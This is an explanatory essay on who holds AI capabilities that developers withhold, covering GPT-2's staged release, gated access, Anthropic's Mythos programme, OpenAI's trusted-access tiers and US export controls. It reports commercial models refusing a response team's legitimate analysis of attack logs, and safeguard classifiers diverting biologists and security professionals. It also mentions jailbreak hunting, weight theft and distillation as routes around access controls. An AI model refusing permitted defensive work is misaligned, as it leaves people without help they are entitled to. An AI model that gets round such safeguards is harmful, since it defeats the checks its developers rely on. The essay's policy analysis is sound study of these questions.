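# Who ends up holding AI capabilities that are withheld from publication

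## What can be withheld, and who can hold it

A withheld AI capability is something an AI system can do, or a finding it has made, that its holders keep from general use or publication. For example, a model may be unusually good at breaking into computer networks, or may have found a weakness in a widely used form of encryption. Its developer then has to decide whom to tell, whom to let use the model, and for how long. AI companies have made such decisions publicly since at least 2019, and the US government began making some of them in 2026.

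A company that declines to publish a dangerous result still has the result. So do the engineers who produced it, the officials whom the company briefs, and anyone who later steals it or works it out independently. Restricting publication changes who has the knowledge but seldom destroys it, so the useful questions about any restriction are who still has the knowledge, who has lost it, and who made that choice. A holder here is any person or body that can use the capability or knows the finding, with or without permission.

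### Five things a developer can keep back

Withholding a capability can mean at least five acts, and a developer can do almost any one of them without the others.

A developer can conceal that a capability exists, which is the most complete form of secrecy, or admit that it exists and conceal the method behind it. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that in December 2026 the two companies confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in current encryption, and that they will not publish their methods.

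A developer can also withhold a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer. If the developer lets anyone download them, the model is called open-weight, and nobody can recall the copies.

Permission to run the model is separate from access to its weights, because a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and still let other people query the model. Under gated access, which researchers also call structured access, only approved users can do so. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the usual reason for this arrangement, which is that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor users and cut them off. The developer does not always choose the users. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited a new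 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers whom the Trump administration had approved.

Permission can also depend on what a user asks. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company's response team asked leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, and safeguards meant for attackers treated the defenders' requests as part of an attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines.

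Finally, the findings a model produces can be published or kept secret, whether or not the model itself is released. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Within a month, they had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws and had not yet disclosed most of them, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). A flaw is a zero-day vulnerability until someone reports it to the people who could fix it, and a list of zero-days is valuable to both defenders and thieves.

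Seven kinds of holder matter, and they get these five things in different ways. Staff usually get them through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it.

| Holder | Existence | Method | Weights | Permission to run | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Know from their own tests | Known to the team that did the work | Within reach of those who run the servers | Yes, through internal deployment | Known to the team that did the work |
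| Executives | Know from staff | Can ask for it | Control who touches them | Decide who else gets it | Decide whom to tell |
| Chosen firms | Learn of it when invited | Seldom learn it | No | Yes, on the developer's terms | Hold what they find themselves |
| Home government | Learns from briefings or its own tests | Only if the developer explains it | Seldom | Can obtain it, and can limit it for others | Knows what the developer reports |
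| Allied governments | Learn second-hand | Only if the home government shares it | No | Only if the developer and the home government agree | Know what the home government passes on |
| Rivals and thieves | Learn from announcements and leaks | Rediscovery, hiring or spying | Theft | Stolen or resold accounts | Theft or rediscovery |
| The public | Learns from announcements and leaks | After publication | Only for an open-weight model | After general release | After a repair or publication |

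No entry in the row for rivals and thieves is a plain "no". Rediscovery, where a second party independently finds what the first has kept secret, requires no access to the secret. A rival with permission to run a model can also use distillation, training its own model on the stronger one's outputs to copy part of its ability. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an example of a leak. Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, offered access to a hosted version in 2022 and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

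Governments have older instruments for the same purpose, which act on different columns of the table. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad or to a foreign person. The law also treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign employee at home as an export, called a deemed export. Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know, and it can cover even the fact that a capability exists. Prior review is a gentler instrument, in which researchers submit a paper to an authority before publication and the authority can ask them to change it or not publish it. Redaction removes the method from the published paper but keeps the conclusion.

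A custodian is a third party that keeps withheld information and decides who may see it. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026, comes close to one. As Commey describes it, Gold Eagle takes in software flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and routes them to defenders in government and critical infrastructure.

### The case for keeping knowledge back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known general case for withholding some knowledge. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors because Bostrom is concerned with knowledge that does damage because it is correct.

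Three of Bostrom's categories bear directly on AI. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general notion without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that such a bomb is possible can help even more, because others then know their effort will not be wasted. An attention hazard arises when the information is already in print and someone points out the dangerous part. An adversary would otherwise have to search through countless ways of doing harm, and a public warning shortens that search.

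A company that announces a dangerous discovery but conceals the method contains the data hazard, but it also tells every capable rival that there is something to find and roughly where to look. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

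Bostrom also doubts that a leader can stay far ahead for long. He suggests that weapons may come in generations, and that a military leader may be able to hide only about one generation of progress from its enemy. A country that advances further may then only cause its rivals to advance too, perhaps to levels where wars become more destructive. One remedy he offers is to invest less in making certain discoveries, so that there is no secret to guard.

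Bostrom's paper supports less than people who cite it sometimes suppose. It establishes that withholding information can be right in principle, which few people will dispute once they have thought about bomb blueprints, but it gives no test for when withholding is right. Bostrom set out to catalogue harms and expressly declined to estimate how common they are or to weigh them against the benefits of information. He was also uneasy about the people who would do the withholding. He warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders for whom "access to classified information is the chief source of their power."

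### Who gains more from publication, attackers or defenders?

Nine years later, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offered a rough test of whether a publication does more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them, so the answer depends on which group gains more. The paper breaks this question into parts that one can examine separately.

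Publication changes little if attackers are likely to discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. They exclude one popular version of the argument, that some other research group will soon publish the same thing. They say a researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They seem right to exclude that argument, since if every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, their own decisions make the expectation true.

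To use what they read, attackers have to notice the publication and understand it, and they may also need equipment, money or skills that no paper can supply. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers. For example, a forger who has a copy of the detector can keep only the forgeries that get past it.

The people who gain most from publication are therefore those with intermediate capability. The most capable attackers would have made the discovery themselves, and the least capable cannot apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what a developer publishes. A scientific insight helps strong teams that could not quite have reached it. Computer code helps weaker teams, because strong ones could write it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. The columns of the table are worth keeping separate because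 each item, once public, creates a different set of new holders.

The same two questions apply to defenders: whether they would have known anyway, and whether they can use the knowledge. Three more apply only to defenders: how many additional people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

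Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that their scope is narrow. They consider deliberate misuse and leave out military instability and unemployment. They also leave out every benefit of open science unrelated to security, such as economic growth or outsiders' ability to hold laboratories to account. A finding that publication helps attackers more than defenders is therefore one input to a decision that could still be to publish.

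### Why a software flaw and a pathogen differ

The last two questions about defenders best explain why different fields have opposite habits. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers could well have found the flaw themselves, because new flaws constantly turn up in software. So the researcher tells the browser's maker, waits for the patch, and then tells everybody.

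Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, some of which could make a pathogen more dangerous. Publishing the method might give an attacker something he could not have found alone. It also warns defenders, but they can do little with the warning for some viruses, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine. The case for publishing is stronger where doctors could develop a treatment in reasonable time, so no single answer covers all of biology.

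Other cases fall in between. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The remedy was to replace locks by hand all over the world. He came from computer security, where people publish such findings, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

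Recent evidence supports the optimistic view of software. Firms with access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese technology firms without it, and Mosk found that they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, though he could not see whether users installed the fixes. Encryption also runs as software, but it looks closer to the master key than to the browser on this scale, because a weakness in the mathematics is harder to repair and requires switching to a different method. The usual candidate is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the earliest possible warning because they found the weaknesses of December 2026, plan to finish switching to it in the first half of 2027, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always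 Existed* (2026).

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing research posed a greater security risk in AI than in software, because AI misuse tends to exploit people, whose weaknesses are hard to fix. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases.

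Part of that argument is out of date, because the capabilities that companies withhold in 2026 include finding flaws in software, the area where defenders do best. Still, the case for disclosing a flaw does not extend to publishing the weights of the model that found it, because a patch fixes only that flaw, while the model can be used to find more.

### Whom a delay delays

Commey turns Shevlane and Dafoe's question about counterfactual possession, which they did not quantify, into a rate. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies will eventually get an adequate substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a foreign release. Scattered defenders will also get one, at their own rate. If an actor obtains a substitute at a constant rate λ, the probability that it has one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt).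 The rates for separate routes add together, so each additional route shortens the expected wait.

Publishing a model helps an actor only if the actor would not already have a substitute. If the model is worth q to its user and the actor obtains a substitute at rate λ, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to the capability the actor can expect to have at time t. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At those rates, attackers have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after a one-year restriction, and defenders have a 50% chance. Publication on day one would have added 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability at that point and 0.50q to the defenders', so the restriction holds back attackers less than the defenders it was meant to protect.

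Commey says this is not an argument for publishing everything. A third group, the opportunists, has hardly any other route to the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of q, and withholding works best against them. Published weights also cannot be recalled. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent gated access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. The share for gated access rose from 7.7% to 32.3% as Commey widened the assumed ranges. Nobody has measured how fast real attackers and defenders obtain substitutes, so confident claims that a given restriction works, or that it doesn't, rest on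 guesses about those two speeds.

### GPT-2 and what came after

The best-known early experiment in withholding a language model began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model and outlined the method, and came with a technical paper and a much smaller version for researchers. The company withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion.

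Larger versions followed in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the intervals left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. From May the company also shared the full model with selected partners. By August four research institutions were studying it, including Cornell University and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute.

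In its August update, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Soon afterwards, one group put the weights of a full-size replica online. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience in language modelling, rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. They argued that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to copy, and they had copied it themselves. Aaron Gokaslan complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was taking many months.

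OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, 264 days after the announcement. Readers in Cornell's study had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so OpenAI judged the extra risk to be low. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and accepted that motivated actors could replicate such models without its help.

GPT-2 is poor evidence that withholding is futile or that it is harmless, though people still cite it as proof of one or the other. We would expect to see no visible misuse if the delay had worked, but also if the model had never been very dangerous. The episode is more useful as evidence of who can hold a withheld capability. The Brown students were in the Goldilocks zone because they had not invented GPT-2 but could build it once they had the paper. For some months, several groups had the capability and the public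 did not know who they were.

AI companies have since gone well beyond withholding one set of weights while publishing the paper. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people at both are debating whether to reserve future models for internal deployment. Outsiders sometimes learn what such a model can do only from its results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, making the finding public while the model stayed private, roughly the reverse of GPT-2. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at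 least 90 days.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. This gap is counted from the closed model's release, so any time the developer spent using the model internally before then adds to its lead. A model that is never released has no date to count from. The weights themselves are also less useful than they were in 2019 to anyone without the hardware to run them. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running them on at least 64 specialised AI chips.

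## Access lists chosen by the developer

With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI could either keep the weights or release them. With GPT-3 a year later, it kept the model on its servers and let approved customers send it text over the internet and get text back. Toby Shevlane, who had already written with Dafoe about attackers and defenders, developed a general theory of this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). He argues that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can lend out the tool while keeping the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

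The older practice was to publish some parts of a system and hide others. Shevlane thought this worked badly for any technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of published information allows only the good ones. Researchers at Microsoft tried it with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the code that makes it produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies, and the rest could not run it at all.

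Gated access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model or apply them through procedure, for example by rejecting applicants who want to use a language model for medical diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls. The main one is to keep the weights private, since anyone who has them can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Capping the number of queries also makes distillation harder. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, and it could change these categories later.

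Under this scheme, a developer can revoke a customer's access to the model but cannot take back the output the customer already has. This mattered little in 2022, when the output was marketing copy. When the output is a list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, every approved user also holds dangerous findings, even after the developer closes their account.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

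On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

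The makers of those three programs had already repaired them. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and nobody can practically reconstruct the text from it. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the full description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This lets the company keep a finding secret until the repair and then prove that it had held the finding since April.

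Project Glasswing was the access list. Anthropic named twelve organisations, of which it was one itself:

- Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which make much of the world's computing equipment and software
- CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products
- JPMorganChase, the only bank among the twelve
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone may read and reuse

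Anthropic gave access to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It later put the initial total at roughly 50. Members shared up to $100 million in credits to run the model, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

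Members mostly used the model on their own code. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which was not among the twelve organizations named in April, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to the European technology news site Techzine. Many members also had the model write fixes and check new code before release.

Repairs came much more slowly than discoveries. Anthropic had been scanning open-source projects too, and it published a tally online in May. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the figures to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, about 6%. Anthropic may have missed some repairs, and many of the reports were probably recent. Even so, six weeks into the project, an attacker could still have exploited well over a thousand flaws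 that Anthropic and the software's maintainers already knew about, if the attacker had found them.

### The NSA had access and CISA did not

Anthropic did not publish the names of its government users, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources. Two of these sources told Axios that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos Preview (*Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). One said the agency was among the unnamed organisations on the access list.

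The NSA's access was awkward because the agency belongs to the Department of Defense, which had been trying since February to cut Anthropic off. In a contract dispute, the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and defended that label in court while the NSA used the company's most restricted model. Britain's equivalent of the NSA was more open about its access, which it said came through the UK's AI Security Institute.

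The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian body that helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. In April it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic had, however, briefed the agency on what the model could do. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly already testing the model. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and the White House's national cyber director was among the officials seeking it for civilian agencies more broadly.

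CISA may have lacked access for reasons other than Anthropic preferring intelligence agencies to civilian ones. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside the agency had kept it from moving faster. Even if a developer puts an organisation on the list, the organisation still has to request access, sign an agreement and find people who can use the model. Whatever the cause, CISA could not run its own tests of the model. Security teams in essential services look to the agency to tell them which threats to deal with first, and the model was about to change those priorities.

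The NSA was reportedly using Mythos for more than scanning its own networks. According to the Financial Times, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping it use the model and adapt it to specialised purposes. The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations.

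That account comes from unnamed people. If it is right, the NSA, which Anthropic had not publicly named as a user, was preparing attacks with a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was too good at attacking, and Anthropic's own staff were helping. This does not strictly contradict what the company said in April. Anthropic promised that the launch partners would use the model for defensive work, and the NSA was not a launch partner. Although the headline presented Project Glasswing as defensive, Anthropic wrote in later paragraphs that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, and that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead.

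An access list lets a developer refuse a government, but the government can make refusal expensive. In 2022, Shevlane hoped that structured access might let a developer deny AI to governments that wanted it for political repression. Anthropic tried something like that with its stand on surveillance, which cost it a $200 million contract.

All twelve organisations named in April were American, and the British institute was the only foreign public body known to have the model. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose only new members for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most members, a major attack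 could affect more than 100 million people.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved users

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that releasing such a model to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released such a model to everyone one week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had judged all existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier.

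The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In the first, Anthropic said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it then chose strength over precision. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it said they were the same underlying model. Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos lacks the cybersecurity classifiers, and at first only Glasswing members could use it. Anthropic planned separately to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists while keeping the cybersecurity ones.

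So the withheld capability was now on the same servers as a public product, and only software that estimates a user's purpose separated the public from it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic conceded that preventing such tricks completely is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could notice them before anyone used them at scale.

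Anthropic reported that the weaker model replaced the stronger one in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average over all users, so it reveals little about those most affected. The classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have been diverted constantly, while a novelist might never have been. Security professionals who weren't on the access list were in the same position as the biologist. They could buy the most capable model on general sale, but its predecessor would answer whenever they asked about their own work.

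With the launch, Anthropic also began storing all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to catch attacks that only show up across many requests. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. When a member uses Mythos to probe its own systems, the stored traffic describes where those systems are weak. Monitoring, one of the main safety arguments for gated access, therefore means that the developer temporarily holds its customers' secrets.

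After the US government ordered a suspension in June, Anthropic looked for ways to share the model's benefits without giving more people access to it. It reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger is greatest when a person can talk to the model directly and steer it. From August, business customers could use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. They got back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair, but could not ask the model for anything else. Security vendors were to build similar products. Customers of these products form a third group between members and outsiders, since they get findings about their own software but cannot run the model freely.

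### The terms in late 2026

In October, Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with an application form. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and each includes access to Mythos with some cybersecurity safeguards relaxed.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
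| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applies with a government photo ID and may also need to provide a live selfie. A company seeking Red Team Access must show background checks, control of its staff's devices and evidence of its testers' skill, such as professional certificates or published research. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, election interference and physical damage. Anthropic keeps the traffic by default and may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic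 after seven days.

Existing Glasswing members go into the top tier, and Anthropic reviews each application for that tier with the US government. In the bottom tier, a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid account can now apply for a model that Anthropic offered to about 50 organisations in April, and can expect an answer in two days.

Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, again as one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, each field through its own verification programme. Fable 5.2 still passes flagged requests to older models, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what members were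 to pay for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. The 30-day storage remains the default, but some customers with an older exemption can keep that exemption until Anthropic finishes a system that leaves the records on the customer's own machines.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-step cyberattacks, while its restricted predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper general model that anyone can buy, beat Mythos 5.1 with 67.6% when Anthropic ran it without safeguards. In April it made sense to keep a list of who could use a single dangerous model. By November several of Anthropic's models were dangerous in the same way, and the company instead restricted who could use them with the safeguards loosened.

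### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with automated identity checks for individuals. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations then reported to have Mythos. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It preferred objective criteria such as proof of identity, which software can increasingly check.

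By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI illustrated them with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploits the flaw and offered safer help. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, went ahead with the live test. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that GPT-5.5-Cyber is hardly more capable than the ordinary model and that OpenAI mainly trained it to refuse less.

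The comparison between the two companies is somewhat weakened because OpenAI was giving broad access to a less restricted version of a model it already sold to everybody, while Anthropic was limiting access to a model it had not released at all. OpenAI also limited its most permissive models to a group it vetted, first security vendors and researchers and then defenders of critical infrastructure, so it still decided centrally who got the capabilities that mattered most. In June, the Trump administration temporarily chose the customers for OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol.

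The two programmes have since become similar. Both companies now check identity, sort users into three levels, require stronger account security from those with more access, and are reluctant to serve anyone whose use they cannot see. The remaining difference is mostly timing, as Anthropic began with a list and moved to an application form, while OpenAI had a form from the start.

### The head start and who chose its beneficiaries

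Anthropic defends the list by saying it gave people time to repair flaws. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Those models' users would not be able to exploit any flaw repaired before then. Fable did not end this head start, because its classifiers block the relevant work. The head start ends when attackers can get an equally capable model without such safeguards.

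The argument is sound but incomplete. The doubling of disclosures that Mosk found among firms with access supports it, but the time helped some members more than others. A company like Microsoft can scan its own code, have its own engineers fix the flaws and release the fixes. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects received reports faster than they could deal with them, as the 97 known repairs suggest. By June Anthropic itself described verifying and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Most of its help came as credits for using the model, but the volunteers' time was scarcer. The $35 million fund it announced in August also consists of credits, but it partly addresses this shortage because some of the money is for automating repairs.

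In 2022, Shevlane anticipated the objection that developers may choose badly who gets access, answer to nobody for the choice, and have products to sell. The April list lends some support to that objection. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all on it, and they also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got early use of a tool that any competing security vendor would have wanted. OpenAI made the same point in its remark about deciding who gets to defend themselves, although as a competitor it had its own reasons for doing so.

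Anthropic can reply that it chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, said that hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools, and kept adding members. The rule works well for shared software, because a repair to the Linux kernel also protects a small hospital outside Project Glasswing. But the repair doesn't fix the hospital's own badly configured network, which an outsider with a comparable model could search and the hospital, in April, could not. Nobody outside Anthropic could check how well it applied the rule, because it published so few of the members' names. It had a decent reason to withhold them, since a full list would also tell thieves where to look for unrepaired flaws.

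In his own reply to the charge, Shevlane denied that opening a model to everyone would spread power evenly. Each user would be free to use it but would have no say over how others use it, and people who already have money or legal authority might gain the most. If handcuffs became widely available, he remarked, the police would still hold the power to make arrests. In his view, the power that gated access gives a developer can be shared only if others help make the rules that govern its decisions, such as a regulator, a civil society body or a common platform with its own experts.

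Anthropic wrote in April that an independent third-party body might be ideal for this work in the medium term. In October, Anthropic itself was still deciding who got access. It named only one outside participant in the reviews, the US government, and a US government agency had reportedly been using the model since the spring.

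## Export licences and government review before release

Export controls restrict access by nationality, whereas a developer's access list selects people by what they do and how well they guard what they find. Under US law, a company can generally share a controlled technology with any American but may need the government's permission to share it with a foreigner. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this law to two of Anthropic's models, and for 19 days no customer anywhere could use Claude Fable 5.

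### How the law sorts people

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, restricts the sharing of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civil and military applications. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Timura and Toussaint (2026). The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

An exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the item, and then whether it is on the list of controlled items. Whether a licence is needed then depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The same machine tool may need a licence for China but not for Norway. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications along with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

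An engineer can export technology by explaining it to a foreign colleague, even inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and its destination is the country where the colleague most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Explaining the technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco can therefore count as an export to Canada. American citizens, green card holders and refugees do not count as foreign persons. For AI models, a deemed export can also happen indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign contractor might never log in to a model but still use a company tool that sends requests to it.

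Nationality is a crude measure of danger, since a British safety tester needs an export licence to use a controlled model and an American criminal does not. Nationality is also much easier to check in a laboratory with a few hundred employees than on a website with hundreds of millions of users.

### Publication takes an item out of the rules

The regulations exclude published information, except for some encryption software. Information counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from an open website. They also exclude fundamental research, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish and ordinarily share widely. A laboratory loses this exclusion if it accepts limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Other countries have different rules, and the Dutch government once required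 an export licence for a paper on flu.

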